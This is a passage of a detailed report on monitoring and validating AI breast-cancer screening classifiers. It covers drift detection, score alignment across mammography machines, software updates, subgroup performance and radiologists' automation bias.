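| 5 | 13% | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 12% | 7 | 0 |
| 7 | 15% | 11 (alarm) | 0 |

No single week has exceeded 16%, which is three standard deviations above normal, so an alarm set at that threshold would not have gone off yet.

The lower sum detects the more dangerous change, in which the classifier starts to give low scores. If the share of women flagged fell to 5%, the lower sum would grow by four points a week and pass the limit in the third week. But a CUSUM chart detects only changes. If a machine's scores have been too low since the first day, as they may have been on the Philips machines in St. Gallen, the low rate will become the chart's baseline.

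Prathapan and colleagues, half of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, tested the method on 12,800 mammography examinations from Emory in Atlanta, all of women without cancer. They used the winning classifier from a public competition and simulated 120 days with 100 examinations each. For the last 60 days, they filtered noise out of the images, which raised the classifier's specificity from 0.837 to 0.876. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each setting.

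| h | k | Average delay before detection | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 4 | 1 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 5 | 1 | 8.9 days | No false alarms |

A more cautious setting takes a few days longer to detect a change but gives far fewer false alarms. At the first setting, a hospital with ten machines would get a false alarm about once a month, and staff might start to ignore the alarms. The longest interval in the table is only a rough estimate, because each of the 1,000 simulations had just 60 days before the change, and together they would have contained only about four false alarms at that setting.

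The change in the Emory simulation was large, at about 1.6 standard deviations of the daily figure. In another simulation, the team lowered an average by 0.6 standard deviations, from 0.86 to 0.83, and detection took 27 days at the fastest setting and 424 days at the slowest. A machine that images 25 women a day instead of 100 has twice as much random variation in its daily rate, so the same drift is harder to detect.

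The simulation also relied on knowing that none of the women had cancer. A hospital doesn't know this on the day of the exam, but it can track the share of women flagged, which in screening almost equals one minus the specificity. It can learn almost nothing about sensitivity from this share. Specificity improved in the Emory simulation, but the filter could also have hidden some cancers, and the team did not measure this.

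### Aligning the scores automatically

After an alarm, a hospital may want to correct the scores without waiting for cancer outcomes. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a method that needs no diagnoses. Some of the team worked at Kheiron, the maker of Mia. The method has three steps:

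1. Collect scores from the original machine, where the threshold is known to work, and recent scores from the new machine. Rank each set.
2. Match scores of equal rank. If 90% of scores are below 0.42 on the original machine and 90% are below 0.60 on the new one, then 0.60 on the new machine corresponds to 0.42. Straight lines fill the gaps between matched points.
3. Convert every later score from the new machine in this way, and keep the old threshold.

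Pan and colleagues applied the same technique to the brightness of images rather than to scores. After alignment, a threshold that flagged 10% of women on the original machine will flag about 10% on the new one.

The team trained a classifier on British mammograms from Hologic machines and used the same source to set its threshold so that sensitivity and specificity were equal. They then tested it on three other makes. On Hungarian images from an IMS Giotto machine, alignment raised the Youden index from 0.295 to 0.651. On British images, the index hardly changed, going from 0.599 to 0.594 for Siemens machines and from 0.644 to 0.640 for GE machines. For those two makes, alignment mainly restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

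About 250 examinations from the new machine were enough to align the scores, and many screening sites could collect that many within days. The team also simulated an upgrade that sharpened the images. Aligning the scores based on the previous two weeks of examinations quickly restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity.

Alignment has an advantage over moving the threshold because a given score keeps its meaning. Roschewitz and colleagues measured how far the scores were from the actual share of cancers among images with similar scores. The average gap was 0.13 on the original machine. On the new machine, it was 0.29 before alignment and 0.14 after. A radiologist who has learned what a score of 0.4 means would not have to relearn it for each machine.

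### When alignment makes things worse

Aligning scores between two machines assumes that about the same share of the women imaged on each have cancer. Suppose a hospital starts to use a screening classifier in a clinic for women with symptoms, where 100 of every 1,000 women have cancer. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the classifier flags 80 women with cancer and 90 without, or 17% of the total. In screening, the same threshold flags about 10%. Alignment would lower the clinic's scores until only about 100 of the 1,000 women were flagged, as if the machine had caused the difference. The 70 or so women no longer flagged would probably include some with cancer, although nothing was wrong with the original scores.

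A change in the women's ages or breast density could mislead the method in the same way. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, one reviewer asked how an automatic procedure could avoid correcting for such changes by mistake. The team responded with an experiment on tissue images, changing only the share that contained cancer. The larger the change, the more the method altered the scores. A large correction can therefore serve as a warning, but the hospital can't tell from it whether the machine or the patients changed. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction, so that a person can look for other causes.

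The reviewer also objected that the AUC itself may differ between machines, in which case aligning the scores can't restore both sensitivity and specificity. Alignment never changes how the women imaged on one machine rank by score, so, like a new threshold, it can't make up for image processing that hides calcifications.

Alignment can even hide such a failure. It keeps the share of women flagged constant, so a CUSUM chart of the aligned scores will look normal however the images change. A hospital that uses alignment should therefore chart the original scores.

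### When the classifier itself is updated

A new version of a classifier can also change the scores. A hospital can check the effect in advance by running both versions on old mammograms with known outcomes. Larsen and colleagues compared Transpara versions 1.7 and 2.1 this way on 117,709 Norwegian examinations, all taken on one model of Siemens machine.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
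| AUC, screen-detected and interval cancers | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Examinations with the top score of 10 | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| Screen-detected cancers with a score of 10, of 737 | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers with a score of 10, of 200 | 90 | 89 |
| Examinations with a score of 1 | 14,347 | 10,563 |
| Cancers with a score of 1 | 14 | 2 |

The new version was better overall, but not for every woman. Of the screen-detected cancers, 58 rose to the top score of 10, while 11 fell below it. Both radiologists had given three of those 11 at least intermediate suspicion, so the signs in those three were not especially subtle. Among the interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it, although the total only changed from 90 to 89. A hospital that compared only totals or AUCs would miss these changes.

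The update would also change the workload. A hospital that files examinations with a score of 1 as normal would file 26% fewer, and those would include fewer cancers. A hospital that sends every examination with a score of 10 to a second reader would send 5% more. Hospitals would need to set new thresholds and CUSUM baselines after the update.

Version numbers don't reliably show how much the software has changed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a German study that used Transpara 1.7.3 without recalibrating it. According to the manufacturer, this version has the same algorithm as version 1.7.0, which the MASAI trial used. A hospital could check such a claim in an afternoon by running both versions on a few hundred stored images, since the same algorithm should give the same scores.

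A fixed test set serves the same purpose on a larger scale. The UK scheme PERFORMS tests screening readers every year on difficult cases with known diagnoses. On 600 of its cases, two successive versions of another product, Lunit Insight MMG, had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.94, a difference that could easily be chance. A fixed set can't reveal a problem with a new mammography machine, because it contains no images from that machine. But if scores on the fixed set stay the same while scores on new patients change, the hospital can rule out the classifier as the cause.

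### Recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to discuss the reasons for a change in performance with the vendor, which may need to recalibrate, retrain or upgrade the model.

Recalibration is the quickest remedy, and it is enough if the classifier still ranks women as well as before, but that is hard to show. With 30 cancers, an AUC of 0.93 has a margin of error of roughly 0.06 either way, so a considerable loss could go unnoticed. A hospital can restore the usual share of flagged women within days, but it may need a year or more of cancers imaged on the machine to confirm that the new threshold catches enough of them. Hospitals with the same model of machine, software version and classifier could confirm this sooner by pooling their cases.

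If the classifier now ranks cases less accurately, only better images or a better model will help. The hospital could ask the machine's manufacturer whether it can restore the earlier image processing. Retraining a commercial classifier is up to its maker, which would need images of cancers from the new machine and would have to test the new version as thoroughly as the first.

In the meantime, the hospital can stop using the classifier for images from the affected machine and keep using it for the others. If the classifier only advised readers, they can continue without it. If it had replaced the second reader, the hospital needs a radiologist to do the second reading for every woman imaged on that machine, which may be hard to arrange at short notice. A hospital should agree on this fallback before it deploys the classifier, or staff may feel they have to keep using scores they no longer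 trust.

The hospital also has to consider the women it screened before anyone noticed the drift. If the scores were too low, some of these women may have received a normal result despite a cancer visible on the mammogram. The hospital can apply the corrected threshold to the stored scores and have a radiologist re-read every mammogram whose score now exceeds it, without waiting for those women's next screening.

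## For which patients is performance unknown?

A hospital can restore a classifier's overall sensitivity while the classifier still performs poorly for some patients, because the overall figure mostly reflects the largest groups. If a classifier finds 90% of cancers in most women but only 60% in a group that accounts for one in 20 cancers, its overall sensitivity is 88.5%, which is unlikely to raise concern.

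Researchers can tell whether a classifier performs differently for a group of patients only if the data identify the group's members and include enough cancers among them. They have tested classifiers on enough cancers in women with very dense breasts to show that performance differs, but on so few in Native American women that the results are almost uninformative. Other datasets do not record which patients belong to which group. The Wisconsin data lack age and ethnicity, for example, and Sweden's MASAI trial did not collect ethnicity.

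### How few cancers are too few?

If a classifier finds 18 of the 20 cancers in a small group of patients, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 68.3% to 98.8%. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 75% in that group would still find at least 18 of 20 cancers about 9% of the time.

Comparing sensitivity between two groups takes far more cancers. If the true sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in the other, a study needs about 200 cancers in each to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At six cancers per 1,000 women, it must screen about 33,000 women from each group. If the smaller group makes up 2% of the women who attend, the programme has to screen about 1.7 million women in total, which is most of a year's screening in England.

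A small study that finds no significant difference between patient groups is weak evidence that a classifier works equally well for everyone. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no significant difference by age, race and ethnicity, or breast density among 202 patients who went on to have a biopsy. The paper describes its sample as small and calls for larger studies.

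### Breast density

Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do, so it can hide them. It also raises a woman's risk of cancer. Marthe Larsen and colleagues at the Cancer Registry of Norway examined how density affects Transpara 2.1 in *Mammographic density assessment by an artificial intelligence model for breast cancer detection in BreastScreen Norway* (*European Radiology*, August 2026). They ran the software on 200,000 past examinations from eight centres, with 1,235 screen-detected and 368 interval cancers, and used it to sort the examinations into four density categories.

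AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports that the AI's AUC fell from 0.955 in the least dense breast density category to 0.857 in the densest, while the rate of interval cancers rose from 0.5 to 3.1 per 1,000 examinations. But performance did not differ significantly between the categories when researchers counted only screen-detected cancers. DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* reports that 93.3% of screen-detected cancers in the densest category and 86.7% in the least dense had the top score of 10.

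These results can all be true because the mix of cancers changes with density. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, the earlier Norwegian study of 99,489 examinations, reports counts that show this change.

| Cancers with the top score | Least dense breasts | Densest breasts |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected | 68 of 81 (84.0%) | 36 of 38 (94.7%) |
| Interval | 3 of 9 (33.3%) | 12 of 25 (48.0%) |
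| Both together | 71 of 90 (78.9%) | 48 of 63 (76.2%) |

The classifier gave the top score to a larger share of each kind of cancer in the densest breasts than in the least dense, but to a smaller share of all cancers. The overall share was smaller because interval cancers, which are harder to detect, made up 40% of the cancers in the densest breasts and 10% in the least dense. There were too few cancers to show a real difference in either direction. With three of nine interval cancers flagged, the confidence interval runs from 7.5% to 70.1%.

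Some earlier studies found no effect of breast density, probably because they did not include interval cancers. Riveira-Martin and colleagues reported that Transpara's AUC did not vary with density, but their study had no follow-up and so no interval cancers. Graham-Knight, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *External Testing of a Commercial AI Algorithm for Breast Cancer Detection*, did find significant differences in performance by density and by whether the mammogram showed calcifications.

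The fall in AUC therefore doesn't mean that Transpara overlooks more of the cancers that radiologists can see, but a low score is still less reassuring for a woman with dense breasts. DenseBreast-info suggests that the software could prevent at least 33% to 41% of interval cancers, because that share had a score of 10 at the earlier screening. This estimate is optimistic, since Transpara gives a score of 10 to roughly one examination in ten, and physicians would have to recall the right women from among them.

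Density also affects false alarms. In a Korean study, *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, the classifier's specificity was 96.1% in non-dense breasts and 93.6% in heterogeneously dense ones, the second-densest of the four BI-RADS categories. The radiologists' specificity fell from 86.5% to 77.9%. The share of cancer-free women with a false alarm was therefore about 64% higher in the heterogeneously dense group for both the classifier and the radiologists.

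### Who counts as having dense breasts?

Larsen's team chose the density cut-offs in advance so that 5% of all examinations would fall in the densest category. Half of the examinations came from Siemens machines and half from Hologic machines. The densest category included 3.3% of the Siemens examinations (about 3,300) and 6.7% of the Hologic ones (about 6,700).

The machines may not be the cause. They were at different centres, and women screened on Hologic machines were more likely to live in urban areas, so the two groups may really have differed. Nobody imaged the same women on both makes to check. But if the equipment is even partly responsible, "extremely dense" does not mean the same thing at hospitals with different machines, and an AUC for that category at one hospital cannot safely be applied at another.

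A woman's density category also depends on how her measurements are combined. Transpara placed a woman's left and right breasts in different categories in 18.5% of examinations. *Comparison of three algorithms to measure breast density on mammograms*, a Dutch study, reports that one version of the program Volpara averages the two breasts and puts a woman in the densest category if the result exceeds 15.5%. *Assessing the Effect of Breast Density on Screening Performance*, from New South Wales, uses the highest value from any image. A woman with densities of 12% and 18% averages 15%, so that version of Volpara would place her in the second-densest category, but a hospital that applied the same cut-off to her higher value would place her in the densest.

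In the Norwegian and Australian studies, the density label came from a product that also scores mammograms for cancer. An upgrade to the mammography machine could change both the density label and the cancer score. Some women would then move to another density category, so comparing the same category before and after the upgrade would involve different groups of women.

### Race, ethnicity and age

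In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) tested their own classifier on 217,672 mammograms from Emory in Atlanta. The dataset is unusually diverse, with about as many images from Black women as from White women, but some groups are still very small.

| | Mammograms | Suspicious mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 96,083 | 3,693 |
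| White | 95,284 | 2,822 |
| Asian | 11,508 | 345 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 1,671 | 67 |
| Multiple | 565 | 14 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 384 | 19 |
| Unknown | 12,177 | 386 |

The counts are of images, and each examination usually produces about four, so the 19 suspicious images from American Indian and Alaska Native women may come from fewer than ten women. The classifier's sensitivity for this group was 75%, 0% and 33% in three age bands. Kundu and colleagues call such estimates unreliable.

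AUC did not differ significantly between racial groups. Flagged mammograms from Black women were less likely to be suspicious than those from other women. The researchers link this to the Hologic machine used for most of the Black women's mammograms, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same model of machine took 88% of all the mammograms.

This test is also limited by its labels, which count a mammogram as suspicious if physicians graded it BI-RADS 4 to 6, whether or not the woman turned out to have cancer. If physicians tended to miss a certain kind of cancer in one group, the classifier could miss it too without any drop in its measured sensitivity.

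Age had a clearer effect. The classifier's sensitivity fell with age, and among White women aged 80 or over it was 51.3%, compared with 67.9% for all women. Yet the AUC rose with age, so the classifier apparently ranked older women's mammograms well but scored the suspicious ones too low for the common threshold.

Kundu and colleagues also tested the winning model from a 2022 competition on that competition's data, 54,706 screening mammograms collected by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The dataset doesn't record race, so they couldn't measure performance by race. They report significantly higher sensitivity for women under 40 than for women in their forties, but the younger group had only five mammograms with cancer, which is too few to support any conclusion.

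#### False alarms in cancer-free women

Studying false alarms takes far fewer women than studying missed cancers, because almost every woman screened is cancer-free. In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) selected 4,855 women at an American academic hospital who had remained cancer-free for two years. They chose similar numbers of White, Black and Asian women and slightly fewer Hispanic women, and scored the mammograms with a commercial product at the vendor's threshold.

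After adjustment for the other characteristics, the odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.8) and 0.7 times as high for Asian women (0.5 to 0.9). If 100 of every 1,000 White women had a false alarm, about 143 of every 1,000 Black women and 72 of every 1,000 Asian women would have one. The odds were 1.9 times as high for women in their seventies as for women in their fifties.

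The study can't show whether the product serves Black women worse overall. If it gives all their mammograms higher scores, it will catch more of their cancers as well as raise more false alarms. If it is less accurate at distinguishing cancer from healthy tissue in Black women, they may have more false alarms and more missed cancers. Only a study that includes women with cancer can separate these possibilities. The same uncertainty applies to Asian women, whose lower rate of false alarms could come with lower sensitivity.

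The pattern recurs in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a 2026 study of women with previous breast surgery or a biopsy clip, a small metal marker left in the breast. We calculated false-alarm rates from the counts it reports. Among cancer-free women with only a clip, 6.1% of White women and 9.8% of other women had a false alarm. In the surgery group, the rates were 6.5% and 8.6%. These rates are not adjusted for age, and women with false alarms were on average about four years older than those without.

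Differences in breast tissue and findings may explain some of the gap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a research model that labels regions of a mammogram as normal or abnormal, and found that race and age no longer predicted false alarms after adjustment for density, the type of finding and other features. The model was more likely to label an abnormal region as normal in White patients than in other patients, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.050). Even if these features explain a gap in false alarms, women in the affected group could still face more unnecessary recalls.

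In external testing, the ensemble from the DREAM Challenge, a mammography software competition, performed worse for Latinx women and for women with a history of breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI may not be generalizable to diverse mammography populations*.

### Women with symptoms

A hospital may want to use its screening classifier for women who come in with a lump or pain. They are more likely to have cancer, and their cancers are often larger, which should make them easier for the software to detect. These women also have more cysts and other benign changes, which could cause false alarms.

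In *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography*, Ngo, Niller and colleagues (2026) tested Lunit INSIGHT MMG on mammograms from 78 women at a clinic in Freiburg, Germany. Fourteen of the women had cancer, one of them in both breasts. The AUC was 0.96 (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.00). But at the preset threshold, the software had far more false alarms than two radiologists who read the same mammograms together without clinical information.

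| | Lunit | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous breasts flagged, of 15 | 14 | 13 |
| False alarms, of 141 cancer-free breasts | 30 | 1 |
| False alarms in dense breasts, of 70 | 26 | 0 |
| False alarms in non-dense breasts, of 71 | 4 | 1 |

The software flagged 37% of the cancer-free dense breasts, yet its AUC in dense breasts was 0.99. It gave nearly all the cancers higher scores than the healthy breasts, but the threshold was too low for this group. A higher threshold would have removed most of the false alarms with little loss of sensitivity in this sample. The software found all the cancers in dense breasts, but with only six cases, that result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

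False alarms do less harm here than in screening, because most of these women will have an ultrasound anyway. But a physician may take a high score as a reason for a biopsy that the ultrasound alone would not have justified. Nobody measured this in Freiburg, where the software ran on mammograms from 2013.

The team excluded 1,517 of the initial 2,118 women because they lacked follow-up images or a tissue diagnosis, so those who remained may not represent the clinic's patients. One of the paper's affiliations is Lunit, which makes the software. Ngo and colleagues cite a study from symptomatic clinics in Hong Kong that reported a specificity of 96.3%, so high false-alarm rates are not inevitable in such clinics.

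### Africa, South Asia and Latin America

A literature search found no external validation of a mammogram classifier in Africa. One may exist, particularly in North Africa, but the review *Advances in Breast Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment in Africa* mostly describes research that combines AI with ultrasound or a physical examination. In one study, a clinic in Gauteng, South Africa, screened 1,617 women with a clinical examination and a product called Breast AI. This approach may suit places with few mammography machines, but a hospital that has one cannot learn from such research how a mammogram classifier would perform on its patients.

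The evidence from South Asia is very thin. *Diagnostic Accuracy of AI-assisted Mammography in Breast Cancer Detection* reports a test at a hospital in Peshawar, Pakistan, where a network trained only on public datasets had a sensitivity of 37% and a specificity of 73%. After further training on the hospital's own mammograms, it had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 69%. The first result is the external validation, and it is poor, especially since radiologists had graded 88% of the hospital's cancers BI-RADS 5 (highly suspicious), so most should have been fairly obvious.

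The apparent benefit of local training is harder to judge. The paper describes a test set of 40 patients with two images each, but the reported accuracy of 71.67% is impossible with either 40 or 80 cases, though it would fit 43 correct answers out of 60. The accuracy figures also imply that about 36% of cases were malignant in the first test and about 53% in the second, so the two versions of the network were probably evaluated on different test sets.

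Malik, Yasmin and colleagues (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Beat Humans in Detecting Breast Malignancy on Mammograms?*, applied computer-aided detection to mammograms from 33 women in Islamabad. All 33 had cancer, so the study provides no information about false alarms.

Evidence from Latin America is better for predicting cancer risk than for detecting existing cancers. Mirai, a model that estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years, has been tested in Mexico and Brazil. The Brazilian data covered 5,900 examinations and 146 cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model*. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* (2024) found that Mirai's predictions were linked to later cancers in Mexican women but that the model needed improvement. A hospital can't use either result to predict how many existing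 cancers a detection classifier would miss. The search found only one test of detection in the region, reported in a conference abstract, *Assessment and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Breast Cancer Detection*, which includes 155 cases from Argentina.

Tests on women of African or South Asian descent in Atlanta or London can't fully fill these gaps. Where there is no organised screening, women tend to come to hospital later and with larger tumours, and the mammography machines may be older. A classifier could find these larger tumours more easily but still have the wrong threshold.

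### Would separate thresholds help?

A hospital could give each group its own threshold, as Kheiron did for each software version in Grampian. Whether this helps depends on why the classifier performs worse for a particular group.

A separate threshold for a patient group can correct scores that are too high or too low, as it can after a change of machine. Shifted scores seem to be the problem with dense breasts in Freiburg. If the classifier ranks the group's cases less accurately, a separate threshold can reduce missed cancers only by increasing false alarms, or the reverse.

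The Norwegian AUCs show how large that trade-off can be. The table below assumes that scores follow bell curves and that cancer-free women have the same distribution of scores in both categories. The cancer rates come from the earlier Norwegian study. The common threshold gives a specificity of 90%, and the separate threshold gives the densest category the same sensitivity as the least dense.

| Per 10,000 women | Least dense, common threshold | Densest, common threshold | Densest, separate threshold |
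|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.955 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Cancers | 45 | 104 | 104 |
| Cancers flagged | 39 | 61 | 90 |
| Cancers missed | 6 | 43 | 14 |
| False alarms | 996 | 990 | 3,436 |

With the separate threshold, the classifier flags 29 more cancers but also raises about 2,450 more false alarms, or 84 for each extra cancer. The benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the extra cancers would be interval cancers, and a physician who sees nothing suspicious on the mammogram may dismiss the flag.

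When Kundu and colleagues tried a separate threshold for White women aged 80 or over, sensitivity rose by 4.71% and specificity fell by 0.41%. If these are percentage points, the classifier flagged about 14 more of the group's 300 or so suspicious mammograms and raised about 22 more false alarms. This is a good trade-off, but sensitivity for this group remained well below the average for all women.

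Age is the easiest characteristic to use, because every hospital records it and it does not depend on the equipment. When Schurz and colleagues chose a threshold using only women aged 70 to 74 and applied it to the whole screening population, two of their three classifiers gave 11% and 23% fewer false alarms but also detected 2% and 9% fewer cancers. But different products can need corrections in opposite directions. The Emory classifier missed more suspicious mammograms in older women, while the product that Nguyen, Ren and colleagues tested gave older women more false alarms.

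Thresholds by race would be much harder to justify on current evidence. A hospital could use data from cancer-free women to raise the threshold for Black women until their false-alarm rate matched that of White women, but it would not know how many more cancers the classifier would miss as a result. To find out, it would need data on hundreds of cancers in Black women, and it would need even more data to set thresholds for smaller groups. It would also have to decide which threshold to use for women of mixed or unrecorded ethnicity.

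If thresholds depend on breast density, a new machine or software version may also move women between density categories and so change their threshold. Women whose cancers don't show on a mammogram are likely to benefit more from a different test than from a lower threshold. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends MRI for women with extremely dense breasts, but a hospital that relies on software to identify them still has to check that a change of equipment doesn't alter who qualifies.

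## Do physicians catch the classifier's mistakes?

When a hospital doesn't know how well a classifier works for some of its patients, or on a new machine, it relies on physicians to catch the errors. Suppose the classifier misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and a reader working without it misses 14, about the same as the first reader in Grampian. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1.4 of every 100 cancers (10% × 14%).

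In general:

share missed by both = share the classifier misses × share of those cancers that the reader also misses

The figure of 1.4 is correct only if the reader misses 14% of the cancers the classifier missed, the same share she misses of all cancers. She could miss more, either because the same cancers are hard for both to detect or because of automation bias, in which seeing the classifier's output changes how she searches or judges.

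Classifiers and readers can miss the same cancers even when the readers never see a score. In the larger Norwegian study of Transpara, the classifier gave its top score to 89.7% of screen-detected cancers but only 44.6% of interval cancers, which the readers had not caught. Together with the overall figure of 79.7%, these percentages imply that about 22 of every 100 cancers were interval cancers. Transpara gave a lower score to about 12 of those 22, compared with the four or five expected if its misses were independent of the readers'. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the earlier mammogram, so neither a reader nor a classifier could have found them.

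### Twelve wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on how seeing a classifier's output affects readers. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. For each one, they saw a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI system, though no such system existed. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

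| Readers | Number | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even the very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, gave the correct grade in only five or six of the 12 misleading cases.

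The drop of about 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it compares them with right suggestions, which help. Choosing the exact BI-RADS grade is hard without help. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten Romanian residents working alone matched the experts' grade in only 46.6% of readings. If the inexperienced readers in the earlier experiment would have done about as well alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 33 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 27.

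A wrong grade also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, since a radiologist who gives a tumour a 4 instead of a 5 will still send the woman for a biopsy. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the figures can't be applied directly to practice because the system was simulated. The researchers chose how often it erred, and they first showed the readers ten cases it graded correctly, which gave them reason to trust it.

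### Cancers that the software left unmarked

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a real product and counted missed cancers. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit's software, which marked every region it scored 10 or more out of 100. Lunit had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 cancer-free cases. Biopsy results or three years of follow-up had established which women had cancer.

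| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the 14 cancers Lunit missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on the 14 cancer-free cases Lunit flagged | 21% | 39% |

In other words, the typical reader found 10 of the 14 cancers alone, and five or six with the software switched on.

Readers' eye movements changed much less. On the cancers that Lunit missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the software and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%. That drop seems too small to explain by itself why readers using the software missed nearly half of the cancers they had found without it. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it, but an average over the whole reading can't show this.

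Average fixations also became slightly shorter, from 0.56 seconds to 0.54. Taib and colleagues report this for the false alarms in their abstract, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports it for the missed cancers. The abstract is probably right, since Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers describing a "quicker, more superficial review" of false-positive prompts.

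Readers became better at dismissing Lunit's false alarms, which is not what one would expect from automation bias. One possible reason is that the software displayed a score with each mark. In an example on AuntMinnie, the software put three marks on a healthy woman's mammogram, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the software, but only two did with it. Readers may have taken a score of 35 out of 100 to mean that the region was not very suspicious, so a mark that the study counted as a false alarm may have reassured them.

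Alternatively, the readers may have been less inclined to recall patients the second time. That would lower their sensitivity and raise their specificity, as happened here, even if they ignored the software. All ten read the cases without the software first, so the study can't separate the software's effect from the effect of seeing the cases again. If half the readers had started with the software, the effect of order would have largely cancelled out. A general reluctance to recall would also have made them miss some of the 26 cancers that Lunit marked correctly. The gaze data count somewhat against this explanation, since the researchers told Hall that eye movements changed only where the software was wrong.

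Before seeing any AI marks, these readers recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women whom Lunit had also wrongly flagged, a specificity of 21%. In Grampian, the first reader's specificity was about 95%. Readers recall more freely in a test, where a false alarm harms nobody, but much of the gap probably arises because tissue that the software flags often looks suspicious to people too.

### Why another eye-tracking study found a benefit

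A year earlier, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had reported the opposite overall result in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. Twelve Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, alone and with Transpara 2.1. Their average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with the software. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but either change could be due to chance.

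When physicians used the software, their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the cancer itself for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. This narrower focus helps when the software marks the right place, but when it doesn't, the cancer lies in the part of the breast that gets less attention.

The two results are compatible because an average over all cancers gives most weight to those the software found. If Transpara missed 10% of the Dutch cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those fell by 32 points, as it did in Nottingham, this would lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. Sensitivity on the other 90% would then have to rise by just under 10 points to produce the observed overall gain of about 5.6 points, which is plausible. A study that reports only the average could therefore show a clear benefit even if, among the cancers the software missed, readers also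 missed nearly half of those they would otherwise have found.

The Nottingham test set has the opposite bias. Taib and colleagues filled almost half of it with cases that the software got wrong, which was the only way to study such cases with 60 mammograms. The test set therefore can't show whether the software helps overall. It also isn't clear how the results would change in practice, because these readers saw so many errors that they had good reason to distrust the software, and readers may rely more on software that is nearly always right.

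Cancer was also far more common in both studies than in screening, where roughly six women in 1,000 have it. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, noted in comments published by Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss targets more often when targets are rarer. In real screening, physicians may therefore overlook more of the cancers the classifier misses than either laboratory figure suggests, whether or not they see its output.

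In his editorial on the Dutch study, Wolfe also noted that the software alone did better than the radiologists using it, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Trusting the software more would have helped radiologists on those images, but trusting it less would have helped on the 14 missed cancers in Nottingham. A radiologist can't tell from an unmarked image whether she should trust the software more or less.

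Gommers argued in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* that the risk from wrong output is relatively low, because several studies have found such software as accurate as radiologists. This may be true on equipment like that in the studies, but not if a change of machine makes the software miss more cancers. In an editorial quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the mammography device or the software.

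### Does experience protect?

In the Cologne-led experiment with simulated suggestions, inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than others to follow a grade that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

A study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found the same pattern. When software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, down from 19. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

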